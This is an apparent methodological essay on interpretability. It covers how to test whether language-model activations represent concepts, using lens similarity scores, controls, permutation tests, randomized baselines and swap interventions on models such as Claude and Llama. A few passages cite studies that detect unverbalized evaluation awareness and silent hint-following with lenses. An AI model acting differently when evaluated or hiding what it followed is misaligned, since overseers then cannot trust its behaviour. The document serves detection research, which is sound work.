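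If "Japan" ranks first out of 128,000 tokens, but only about 20 words related to the prompt had any real chance of coming first, the odds of that result by chance are closer to 1 in 20 than 1 in 128,000. Using the full vocabulary would overstate the evidence by a factor of 6,400. This mistake is easy to make, and Kamitani and Shirakawa call it "phantom evidence". We can't calculate the number of real competitors from the size of the vocabulary, so we have to estimate it with controls.

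### Which controls exclude which explanations

| Control | Trivial explanation it excludes |
|---|---|
| Control words | Any word of this frequency, length or topic would score as high |
| Matched prompts without the concept | This word scores high in any prompt of this kind |
| Shuffled labels | The match between scores and labels is luck |
| Untrained or randomized model | The input words or the architecture produce the score without any learned processing |
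| Correction for the number of tests | One of many attempts was bound to succeed |
| Layer chosen on separate data | The layer looks good only because someone picked it for looking good |
| Word counts | The text itself gives the answer away |

A single control word isn't enough, because its score could be unusually high or low by chance. *GEMS* (2026) added vectors for different moral viewpoints to a model's activations and counted how often the probability of matching words rose. It rose in about 77% of cases on average, compared with about 48% for random vectors, but individual runs with random vectors ranged from 10% to 76%. A single random run could therefore have made the real vectors look no better than random, or far better than they were. With 19 control words as closely related to the prompt as the target, the chance that the target comes first by luck is 1 in 20.

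The likely answer also makes a good control word. Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes a Qwen replication whose comparison words included the answer and the Chinese word for the intermediate concept. If the answer "yen" scores as high as the intermediate concept "Japan", the lens may be picking up the answer.

The choice of target words matters as much as the choice of controls. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the J-lens just before a model's reply to predict whether the reply would contain a certain marker. It measured success by AUC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. One set of words reached a median of 0.531 over four benchmarks, and an extended set reached 0.717. Both sets were tested on the same activations, so the first set's poor result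 didn't show that the activations lacked the information. But a researcher who tries several word lists and reports the best one has to allow for this additional search when judging the score.

Matched prompts should differ from the originals in the concept and as little else as possible. Differences in length are easy to miss. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) controls for length by grouping responses of similar length, choosing the grouping in which token count alone is worst at separating the two classes. The same check works for any property we can count. If prompt length alone separates the prompts about Japan from the controls with an AUC of 0.7, a lens score with the same AUC is no evidence that the model represents Japan.

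### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test measures luck directly. We compute the result, for example the average score of the right country minus that of the wrong one, then shuffle the labels that mark which country is right and compute it again. After $B$ shuffles, of which $k$ gave a result at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

The p-value from a permutation test is the probability of doing at least this well if the labels had nothing to do with the scores. With $B$ shuffles, it can't be smaller than $1/(B+1)$, so the minimum is 0.048 for 20 shuffles and 0.0099 for 100.

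A control that shuffles across all examples is often too easy to beat. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would let the model solve a task when moved into another prompt. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes still beat their controls, by an average AUC margin of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position couldn't explain the whole result. For countries, the equivalent is to shuffle only among prompts with the same template and two cities.

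Shuffled labels have a longer history in work on probes, where the worry was that a probe might learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to recognise parts of speech from the activations of ELMo. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept in every sentence, and trained the same probes on these labels. A probe could learn this *control task* only by memorizing which word had which label. They called the difference between the two accuracies *selectivity*:

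| Probe and ELMo layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network, layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The small neural network was not meaningfully better than the linear probe at the real task, but it was much better at memorizing. Ranking the layers by selectivity instead of accuracy also reversed their order. Layer 1 had slightly higher accuracy, perhaps only because each word's identity is easier to read there.

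Others soon objected to these control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same label in the control task, so the two tasks differ in more than randomness. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that other tests had shown to be selective still got 74% on random labels. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on such a task. That doubt seems right to me here, because activations contain the identity of the word, which is all the control task requires. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed measuring how compactly the activations let us describe the labels, which takes the effort of learning into account. Barez and colleagues were still presenting control tasks as a baseline for probes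 in 2026.

The two basic comparisons involve no training, so they can't memorize labels, but a classifier trained on activations or lens scores can. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained small neural networks, called probes, to find answers that the logit lens had missed. When the task was to name an object's colour, the right answer was among the probes' top ten more than 82% of the time. A control in the style of Hewitt and Liang showed that the probes were relying on how common each colour was among the answers, and Nadaf discarded six apparent successes.

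### Untrained and randomized models

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" related to the people's emotions because they hadn't corrected for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues cite this result in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) to argue that interpretability has a similar problem. They ran 300 film reviews through a BERT model with random weights and found many directions in its activations that correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. Correcting for multiple tests would remove these correlations, but the paper also describes cases that no such correction fixes.

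One experiment trained sentiment probes on 1,000 reviews and compared the real BERT with 100 randomly initialized copies. Probes on every layer of the real model did much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. A review that contains "awful" is probably negative, and random layers preserve enough of the word's identity for a probe to detect it. For parts of speech, only the middle layers gave better results than the random copies. Layers that did no better than the random copies may still contain the information, but it could have come from the input words, so the probe's accuracy is no evidence that those layers computed it.

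The third experiment kept the trained embeddings of Pythia 160M and randomized only the layers. The embeddings of place names alone predicted about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. This fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network. Much of the model's apparent map of the world is already in the embeddings, so its activations seem more impressive when compared only with guessing.

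The most useful version of this control for similarity scores keeps the trained embeddings and randomizes the layers. "Japan" can still score high at "Tokyo" because the two words' embeddings are similar, so any advantage of the real model over this baseline must come from its trained layers. Randomizing the embeddings too would remove the relation between "Tokyo" and "Japan", and almost any real model would then score higher than the baseline.

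Randomly rotating the activations, another control on the paper's list, has a similar drawback when they are compared with fixed word vectors. The rotation points each activation in a random direction, so the scores have the ideal spread of 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions even if the model's vectors effectively fill only 100 of those dimensions.

Cárdenas Piepereit tested whether 12 pairs of related words and, as a stricter test, 12 pairs of synonyms had more similar activations than random pairs, in both trained and randomized models. Related words did at all five tested layers in Qwen2 and Mistral, while none of 20 tests on randomized versions of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 was significant, so the similarity required trained weights. But in the middle layers, synonyms were significantly more similar than random pairs only in Mistral. At one layer of Phi-3, synonyms had an average similarity of 0.689,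 compared with 0.805 for random pairs. With only 12 pairs, a nonsignificant result isn't strong evidence of absence, but the difference between related words and synonyms suggests that in three of the four models the scores reflected which words occur together more than what they mean.

### Many tests and the choice of layer

Cárdenas Piepereit ran 60 such tests. At a threshold of 0.05, about three would pass by chance even if there were no real effect. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.00083. A permutation test then needs at least 1,199 shuffles, since fewer can't produce such a small p-value. The study used the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass.

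Both methods require a full count of the tests, including those on abandoned word lists and unreported layers. A permutation test can include the search by repeating it across all layers, positions and word lists after each shuffle and keeping the best result. Comparing the real best result with these shuffled best results accounts for both the search and the similarity between neighbouring layers.

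Another way to avoid the problem is to choose the layer on one set of prompts and test it on another. The two sets shouldn't share countries. If "Japan" helped to choose the layer, a peculiarity of its vector can make the same layer look good again in the test. Kamitani and Shirakawa distinguish this leakage from ordinary searching because independent data fixes it but correcting for the number of tests doesn't.

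Whether a best-layer score is misleading depends on the claim. Nadaf counted the logit lens as failing only if its top-ten accuracy was 10% or lower even at its best layer. Picking the best layer favours the lens, which makes it safer to conclude that the lens failed but would exaggerate any success.

Prompts from one template aren't independent either. If the scores on 50 prompts have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, their average is about as precise as an average over five independent prompts. An earlier study of three tasks found a correlation of -0.572 between how similar two steering vectors were and how well one worked in place of the other. With 12 tasks and six models, Nadaf found correlations between -0.20 and 0.13, and cosine similarity explained at most 1.1% more of the variation after accounting for the task. The original correlation came mostly from differences between the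 three tasks, even though the study had hundreds of pairs of vectors.

### Can word counts do as well?

A detector that reads activations is useful only if it finds something the text doesn't already show. The usual baseline, TF-IDF, counts the words in each text and gives more weight to words that occur in few texts. A simple classifier predicts the label from these weighted counts, without access to the model.

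A commenter on *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* compared a detector based on a publicly available J-lens for Qwen 2.5 7B with one based on word counts. The task was to detect when a model had silently followed a hint, and whether it had done so was known for every case. The lens detector scored 0.746 on held-out data and word counts scored 0.690. The lead of 0.056 was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance. The lens detector may still be slightly better, but the test didn't establish that.

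The same comment includes a matched-prompt control, which gives prompts without a hint the labels of their versions with one, so there was no hidden behaviour to find. The lens scored 0.591 on these, with an interval from 0.532 to 0.659. The commenter calls this chance and concludes that the lens didn't produce false positives. I don't think that's right if guessing gives 0.5, as it does for AUC, because the whole interval is above 0.5. The prompts with and without hints share their questions, and some questions may simply make a model more likely to follow a hint. This effect of the questions could account for more than a third of the detector's lead over guessing.

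After the commenter removed the model's written reasoning, the lens still scored 0.620, compared with 0.59 after removing random stretches of text of matched size. Several detectors trained for the purpose failed completely without the written reasoning. So the lens may be more robust than other detectors without being clearly better than counting words.

### From a raw cosine to a verdict

The following complete calculation uses invented numbers. The prompt is "He left Cairo for Tokyo. The number of letters in the name of the country he is now in is", and the claim is that the relevant country, Japan, can be read from the activation at the last word.

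At layer 20, the raw cosine between this activation and the output embedding of "Japan" is 0.31. Centring lowers it to 0.12. Unrelated words have centred cosines with a standard deviation of 0.03, so "Japan" is four standard deviations above the average. About four words in a vocabulary of 128,000 would score this high by chance, but we chose "Japan" in advance, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

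However, "Egypt" scores 0.08, also far above the average. Both countries are related to the prompt. To separate the relevant country from the merely related one, we use both orders of the cities and both questions:

| Cities | Question | Relevant country | "Japan" | "Egypt" | Relevant minus other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left Cairo for Tokyo | Now in | Japan | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Left Cairo for Tokyo | Left | Egypt | 0.11 | 0.09 | -0.02 |
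| Left Tokyo for Cairo | Now in | Egypt | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Left Tokyo for Cairo | Left | Japan | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The average difference is 0.015, and only this much of the original 0.31 is evidence about the claim. Each country is relevant in two of the four prompts, so a general tendency of "Japan" to score higher cancels out. The answer is always "five", so the next word can't explain the difference. Word counts can't explain it either, because reversing the cities changes the relevant country without changing which words occur.

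One pair of countries is weak evidence, so we use 20 pairs to choose among 32 layers and another 20 pairs, with no country in common, to test the chosen layer. Layer 20 has the highest average difference in the first set, 0.021. Its average in the second set is 0.015. Some decline is normal because the first figure was the highest of 32.

For the permutation test, we swap "relevant" and "other" in randomly chosen pairs, which reverses the sign of their differences. Of 1,999 shuffles, 10 give an average of at least 0.015, so $p = 11/2000 = 0.0055$. We also tried input embeddings and the J-lens, so we multiply $p$ by three to correct for testing three scores, which gives 0.0165. In 20 models with trained embeddings and random layers, the average never reaches 0.015, which gives $p = 1/21 = 0.048$.

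To calculate the probability that the claim is false, we need the likelihood ratio and a starting probability; the p-value doesn't measure this. Suppose a real effect would pass these tests 80% of the time. Without a real effect, suppose there is a 5% chance of passing by luck (the threshold we set) and another 5% chance of passing through an unnoticed design flaw. The ratio is then $0.80/0.10 = 8$, which raises the probability of a claim that started at 20% to about 67%. Even if we eliminated luck entirely, the possible flaw would limit the ratio to 16 and the probability to 80%. At that point, a second test with a different kind of prompt would be more useful than another thousand prompts of the same kind.

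The relevant country is probably readable at layer 20, though only faintly. It scored higher than the other country in 50 of the 80 test prompts, or 62.5%. If "Japan" scores higher than "Egypt" in one new prompt, the likelihood ratio for Japan being the relevant country is only $0.625/0.375$, or about 1.7.

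## Testing whether the model uses what the similarity suggests

Even if researchers can read "Japan" from an activation, the model may not use it to find the currency. They check this by changing the activation during a run and seeing how the answer changes. The changes that count as evidence depend on what it means for a model to represent something, and philosophers have tried to define representation precisely enough to test.

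### Criteria for representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property of its input:

1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the model uses this information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

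Similarity alone can meet only the first criterion. In Harding's sense, activations carry information about a property if knowing them reduces uncertainty about it. This definition makes no sense for a single activation, so "Japan" ranking first in one prompt isn't enough, though a test with many pairs of countries can be.

To test whether a model uses information about a property, Harding would make an activation less informative about that property, change as little else as possible, and check whether the output gets worse in an expected way. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If removing information about singular and plural changes this to 50% each, the model was probably using that information. If the model instead says "was" 99% of the time, its output has changed, but this isn't evidence that it used the subject's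 number.

Harding's example of misrepresentation is a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because an activation represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, we can correct the activation and see whether the model then classifies the sentence as grammatical. A lens can suggest where to look for such errors. If a model answers "peso" to the question about Tokyo and the lens shows "Mexico", we could replace "Mexico" with "Japan" and see whether the answer becomes "yen".

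Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, agrees with Harding that a representation must carry information and requires that this information play a causal role in behaviour, but rejects two other parts of Harding's account. Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, whereas Yetman thinks a representation should help explain behaviour across many tasks, as a map of Toronto explains how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other. Yetman also drops Harding's third criterion, that misrepresentation must be possible. A map that shows the highways correctly and the other streets incorrectly serves a driver who stays on the highways as well as a perfect map would, so misrepresentation doesn't always explain failure. But Harding requires only that errors are possible, and this map contains errors, so the example doesn't count against the criterion.

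*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers the third criterion redundant for its purposes, because testing use already involves switching internal representations of true and false. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) keeps it, and describes a network that gives the wrong label because it represents two different inputs as the same. The disagreement makes little difference to the experiments, because swapping one concept for another deliberately makes the activations wrong. If the model then gives the matching wrong answer, that is evidence for both use and misrepresentation.

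### Steering, ablation and swapping

*Steering* adds a word's vector $v$ to the activation, with a strength $\alpha$ that the researcher chooses:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

*Ablation* removes whatever the activation has along that vector:

$$h' = h - \frac{v\cdot h}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$$

A *swap* replaces one concept with another. We first write the activation as a sum of the source vector $v_s$, the target vector $v_t$ and a remainder $r$ that is perpendicular to both, and then exchange the two amounts:

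$$h = c_s v_s + c_t v_t + r \quad\longrightarrow\quad h' = c_t v_s + c_s v_t + r$$

Take invented vectors (1, 0, 0) for "Japan" and (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "Mexico". The activation (3.6, 0.8, 2) is the sum of 3 units of "Japan", 1 unit of "Mexico" and the remainder (0, 0, 2). Its dot products with the two words are 3.6 and 2.8, which makes the amounts look nearly equal, but most of the score for "Mexico" comes from its overlap with "Japan". The swap changes the activation to 1 unit of "Japan" and 3 of "Mexico" plus the same remainder, or (2.8, 2.4, 2). Ablating "Japan" would instead give (0, 0.8, 2), which also lowers the score for "Mexico" from 2.8 to 0.64, even though the intervention was meant to remove only "Japan".

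Researchers usually repeat the change at every position and over a range of layers, because attention could otherwise bring the original concept back from another position. Even then, a change that has no effect is hard to interpret. Harding's version of ablation must lower every plausible probe's confidence about the property, but removing a single word's direction rarely does that.

The opposite risk is that the intervention damages something unrelated. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) applied the Jacobian lens to Minerva-7B on 25 questions, most of which contained a false assumption. Erasing the direction for the falsehood made the reply worse in 3 of the 25 cases, and the paper concludes that the lens is more useful for reading activations than for changing them. Barez and colleagues are more positive about interventions with Jacobian lens vectors, and consider the logit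 lens and the tuned lens mainly reading tools. But *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* cites earlier work that changed a model's answers along directions found with the logit lens, so the lenses may not differ that sharply.

Harding suggests comparing any intervention with random ones that move the activation equally far. For swaps, a useful control is to exchange two unrelated words while moving the activation by the same amount, which shows how easily the answer changes when the words are irrelevant to it.

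### Making the model name another word

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about to write "Soccer" as its choice of sport, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the J-lens vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", and the model wrote "Rugby" instead. They repeated this in 14 categories, always choosing a target outside the model's ten most likely answers. The target reached the top five in 88% of trials.

They then tested whether other vectors for the same concept would work as well. For each concept, they took the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" that concept and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting vector into a sum of 16 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part held only 6 to 7% of the variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The remainder's success rate fell to zero when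 the researchers held the amounts of the relevant J-lens vectors at their original values throughout the run. This suggests that even the remainder's small effect depended on later layers writing the new concept into the J-lens directions.

The comparison used changes of equal size. A part with 6.5% of the variance is about a quarter as long as the whole vector, so equalizing the sizes strengthened the lens part nearly fourfold relative to the remainder. The results therefore show which direction has more effect per unit of length, but not that 6 to 7% of the variance produces most of the effect in an ordinary run.

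A second experiment partly addresses this concern. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked what it noticed. When they added the vector for "lightning" throughout the user's message, the model reported a thought about lightning. The lens part of a concept vector produced such reports nearly as often as the J-lens vector, while the rest of the concept vector produced few even at several times the strength.

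### Does pushing along a word's direction just make the model say it?

The J-lens vector for "Rugby" is by definition the direction that makes the model more likely to write "Rugby". Of all small changes of a given length, a change along this vector raises the score of "Rugby" the most, on average over contexts and ignoring the final normalization. We should therefore expect adding the vector to make the model more likely to write "Rugby". The failure of the remainder is also less surprising because the researchers had already subtracted the J-lens vectors that best matched the concept. The swaps between sports therefore mainly show that the model is disposed to write a word, which is different from using the word's meaning.

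The experiment with "lightning" provides slightly more evidence. The model wrote "lightning" only where its report of the thought needed a word, so the added vector didn't make it write the word regardless of context. But the output was still the injected word.

Two-step questions avoid this problem because the swapped word is not the answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the top answer changed from 8 to 6. Making the model more likely to write "ant" would not by itself explain the change to 6.

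On 50 such prompts, with the replacement chosen at random from the same category, the matching new answer came first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This measure is demanding because the swap has to produce one particular answer, not just disturb the old one.

Some single cases are even harder to explain as a push toward a word. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model planned to rhyme with "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" at every position produced "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The word before the rhyme also changed, which makes sense if the model was using the planned rhyme to choose the words leading up to it. In the earlier example with choices A and B, swapping the words for repeating and switching reversed the choice in both directions, although the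 answer was only a letter.

The researchers also compared the lens part with the remainder on 90 two-step prompts. This time, they built each vector from prompts that implied the same intermediate concept in different ways and asked different questions about it. Swapping the lens part, which held about 10 to 15% of the variance, changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, and swapping the plain J-lens vectors did so in 60%. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, a much larger share than in the naming task. Directions outside the lens evidently matter more for computing something than for naming something.

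Holding the J-lens amounts at their original values reduced the 28% to 6%. The researchers conclude that the remainder works mainly by changing what later layers write into the lens directions. That's reasonable, but the clamp also keeps the original concept in place at every layer, where it can compete with the new one. The drop to 6% therefore doesn't show that the remainder would be useless if the original concept were absent.

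### France and Paris

Similarity between vectors can still make a result misleading on a two-step question. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of the country that makes champagne is", and replacing the vector for "France" with the one for "China" changes the answer from "Paris" to "Beijing". The model may have looked up China's capital. But the vector for "France" probably resembles the one for "Paris", and likewise for "China" and "Beijing", so the swap could have replaced part of the answer directly.

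Suppose the vectors for "France", "China", "Paris" and "Beijing" all have length 1, with a cosine of 0.5 between each country and its own capital and 0 between every other pair. If the activation contains 2 units of "France", replacing them with 2 units of "China" lowers its dot product with "Paris" by 1 and raises its dot product with "Beijing" by 1. Swapping the countries therefore has a weaker version of the effect of swapping the capitals, and it could change the answer even if the model never used the country as a step.

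Alternatively, the model might represent something generally French, separately represent that the answer should be a capital, and add the two. "Paris" would then score high without the model first identifying France and then looking up its capital.

The layers at which each swap changes the answer help distinguish these explanations. Suppose the model identifies the country by layer 40 and looks up the capital at layer 60. Swapping the countries between these layers should then change the answer, because the lookup will read "China". Swapping the capitals should do little, because the lookup will still read "France" and write "Paris" afterwards. After layer 60, the reverse should hold. If the country swap worked only through its overlap with the capitals, both swaps should start changing the answer at the same layer.

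In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier than the answer swap, taking the median over successful trials. This is good evidence against simple overlap. It also counts against a single shared French direction, which should make both swaps work at about the same layers. But the median doesn't show how prompts differ. In the reproduction on Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts, so it makes sense to compare the layers for each kind of question.

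A three-step arithmetic problem gives similar evidence. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", the J-lens on Opus 4.5 showed 21 first, then 42 about eight layers later (with the network's depth scaled to 100 layers), and 49 only near the end. The researchers found the same order when they moved activations between runs to see at which layers each value mattered.

Another experiment is weaker evidence against overlap than it looks. The researchers applied the same country swap to questions about a country's capital, language and continent, and did the same with months, animals and numbers. The matching answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength. These trials show that the same vector can change the answers to many kinds of question. However, "China" could resemble "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia", and the question could determine which one the model gives. The comparison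 between layers is therefore better evidence that the model computes an intermediate step.

### The same word, used in one task and not in another

A high score can reflect a concept that the model uses for one task and ignores for another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish, without naming the language, and set several tasks. The J-lens showed the language's name about equally often in all of them. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French":

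| Task | Original answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches languages (it includes a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the first three kinds of answer changed to match the swap on nearly every trial, while the last two hardly changed. Someone who saw only the lens output would have had no reason to treat the tasks differently. This supports Harding's decision to define use for one task at a time, at least for experiments. Yetman could reply that the model also represents Spanish in other activations, which explain the rest of its behaviour.

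The researchers made this swap only at the question's tokens, so the model could still identify the language from the passage when continuing it. That might explain some of the difference between the tasks.

A second experiment avoided this by changing all positions. The model had to continue text of a fixed line width, putting line breaks in the right places, which requires some record of how many characters a line contains. No number words appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the width directly, numbers appeared in the lens at 20 positions of one passage, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

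The swap predictably did nothing during ordinary continuation, because exchanging two amounts near zero barely changes an activation. But the model still broke its lines correctly while the lens showed no number, so it was using the information in a form that didn't resemble any number word.

It's unclear how widely this pattern holds. In a related test on Sonnet 4.5, asking about a property of a text, such as the tense of its verbs, made the name of that property appear in the lens. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) repeated the paper's tests on models that run the same layers several times. In its version of this test, the concepts ranked no better than matched control words, and asking about them in the prompt made no difference.

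### Function vectors that don't resemble the answer

A *function vector* is an activation difference that makes a model perform a task. To build one for naming capitals, Nadaf averaged the activations at the end of 15 prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average over 15 prompts without any. Adding this difference to an activation in a new prompt can make the model name the capital even if the prompt contains no examples.

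Nadaf expected to find cases where the logit lens could read the answer but steering failed. The results mostly went the other way. Across 12 tasks and six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with an accuracy above 10% counting as success, the 72 combinations divided as follows:

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens misses the answer | 10 | 1 |

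In the most extreme case, adding a function vector at layer 4 of Llama 3.1 8B produced the right capital 88% of the time, but the logit lens ranked the capital in its top ten in at most 5.6% of cases at any layer.

Nadaf first tested whether a change of coordinates could explain the misses. A simplified tuned lens recovered only 1 of 14 such cases (the count differs slightly in this part of the study). However, this result doesn't rule out most changes of coordinates, because the lens could only stretch and shift each entry of the activation separately. It couldn't move information from one entry to another, so it would have missed "Japan" in the earlier two-dimensional example, where a later layer copied the first entry into the second.

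Small neural networks trained as probes found the answer in 5 of the 10 cases. In those cases, the activation contained the answer in a form that comparison with the output embeddings didn't reveal. For the first letter of a word in one version of Gemma 2, the probe had the right letter in its top ten 91% of the time, compared with 8% for the logit lens.

No method detected the other five cases, but three of them involved naming an object's colour, and the probes had only learned which colours were common. The test therefore doesn't show whether the activations contain the answer for colours.

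The study also scored the two methods differently and on different runs. Steering counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in a short generated text, usually up to five tokens. The study applied the lens to activations from runs without steering, and counted a success if the answer's first token was among the lens's top ten.

Nadaf also applied the lens after steering, and on Llama the capital was still in the top ten in at most 7.8% of cases. That's hard to reconcile with the 88%, because after the last layer the logit lens gives the model's own prediction, so a capital the model is about to write should appear there. The model may have written other words first, or Nadaf may have checked the lens for a different token, such as "Paris" without its leading space. Until someone scores both methods on the same token and the same run, the ten cases are only moderate evidence of hidden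 information.

Comparing the function vectors themselves with the output embeddings gives better evidence. Even for tasks where steering worked more than 90% of the time, such as forming plurals, the output embeddings closest to the vector belonged to tokens like "deo" and "aber". On average, at most 3.5% of the top 50 tokens were correct answers to the task. This makes sense if the vector determines what the model does with its input instead of encoding a specific answer. A vector for "give the plural" need not resemble the embedding of "cats" to control whether the model writes that word.

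### Soft prompts that read as the wrong text

A *soft prompt* is a sequence of vectors given to a model in place of the input embeddings of words. Training adjusts these vectors, but not the model, until the model performs some task. Since the vectors go where word embeddings normally would, one can try to read the prompt by replacing each vector with its closest word.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the resulting text can be completely misleading. They trained soft prompts for five classification tasks on GPT-2 Large, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. They also chose an unrelated text for each prompt and penalized the vectors for moving away from its embeddings:

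$$\text{loss} = \text{task loss} + \gamma\,\frac{\lVert p - e(\text{text})\rVert^2}{L}$$

Here $p$ is the soft prompt, $e(\text{text})$ the embeddings of the chosen text, $L$ the number of tokens and $\gamma$ the strength of the penalty. The 62 texts included instructions for other tasks and random sentences from a large collection. With a small penalty, the words closest to the soft prompt overlapped with the chosen text by about 94% or more on four of the five tasks and by 86% on the fifth. For film reviews, accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 91.9%. A prompt that made GPT-2 classify reviews could therefore, when read through its closest words, look like an instruction to do something else.

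The closest word is the one with the highest similarity score, but many different vectors share the same closest word, and the model can respond to the differences between them. In GPT-2 Large, a prompt of 14 tokens has about 18,000 adjustable numbers, so there are many ways to solve a task without changing any closest word. This fits the finding that the mismatch grew with longer prompts and larger models. With only four tokens, the researchers couldn't get more than 60% overlap without losing accuracy.

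The researchers trained these prompts to be misleading, so we can't infer that the words closest to ordinary activations are misleading as often. But soft prompts trained without the penalty also tended to have irrelevant closest words. The study is therefore a clear counterexample to the idea that a vector close to a word must affect the model the way that word does.

### What to do with a low or a high score

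A low score for "Japan" doesn't show that the model isn't using the country. A better test is to build a vector from the activations themselves, by averaging over prompts that imply Japan in different ways and subtracting the average for other countries. If swapping this vector for the corresponding Mexico vector changes "yen" to "peso", the model uses the country in a form that the word's vector doesn't capture. Repeating the swap with the word's own vector would add little, because in the 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps failed mostly where the activation had a low cosine with the original word's J-lens vector.

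A high similarity score is a good reason to swap "Japan" for "Mexico" and check whether the answer becomes "peso", a prediction best fixed in advance. Swapping two unrelated words serves as a control. Swapping "yen" for "peso" directly should start to work only in later layers. The country swap is also worth trying on a question where the country doesn't matter, such as how many letters "Tokyo" has. If that answer changes too, the swap is disturbing more than the model's representation of the country.

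## Three published claims examined step by step

Researchers have used the similarity between activations and word embeddings to argue that multilingual models work internally in English, that a lens can expose a word a model has learned not to reveal, and that people can read some models' wordless reasoning as words. All three rely mainly on output embeddings. They differ in how well the experiments exclude simpler explanations, and in whether anyone changed the activations to see the effect on the model's behavior.

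### Do multilingual models work in English?

In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues studied Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. A typical prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then gave "fleur" and left its translation blank. The model correctly answered "花" (flower). The word "flower" was in neither the prompt nor the answer, so copying and next-word prediction couldn't explain why it would appear in an activation.

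The researchers applied the logit lens at the last position and compared the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English equivalent. They used 139 Chinese words, chosen so that each word and its English equivalent had their own tokens. In the first half of the layers, neither word had a noticeable probability. The English word's probability then rose sharply, and the Chinese word's overtook it near the end. This happened in all three sizes of Llama 2, both in translation and in filling in a missing word. The researchers avoided the tuned lens because its training would have pushed every layer's output toward the Chinese answer.

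In the largest model, activations had low cosine similarity to output embeddings in general until about layer 70 of 80, so most of each activation had little to do with any next word. The researchers proposed that the middle layers represent concepts, not that the model translates everything into English. They suggested that English words lie closest to these concepts because the model was trained on so much English.

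The tokenizer may also contribute. When the model only had to repeat a word, Chinese rose alongside English, while in the other languages English rose first. All the Chinese words had their own token, as did 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words.

Neel Nanda suggested a simpler explanation for such results when reviewing the Jacobian lens paper. The vectors for "flower" and "花" are probably similar, differing mainly in a part that marks the language. If English output embeddings also tend to be longer, the English word will get the higher score even when the activation favours neither language.

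The lengths of the output embeddings in Llama 2 vary enough for this to matter. For the largest model, Wendler and colleagues report an average length of 1.52, with a standard deviation of 0.23, and activations about 90 long after normalization. Suppose an activation has a cosine of 0.15 with the vectors for both words, and the English vector is one standard deviation longer than the Chinese one. The English word's logit is then higher by $0.23 \times 90 \times 0.15 \approx 3.1$, which makes it about 22 times as likely as the Chinese word.

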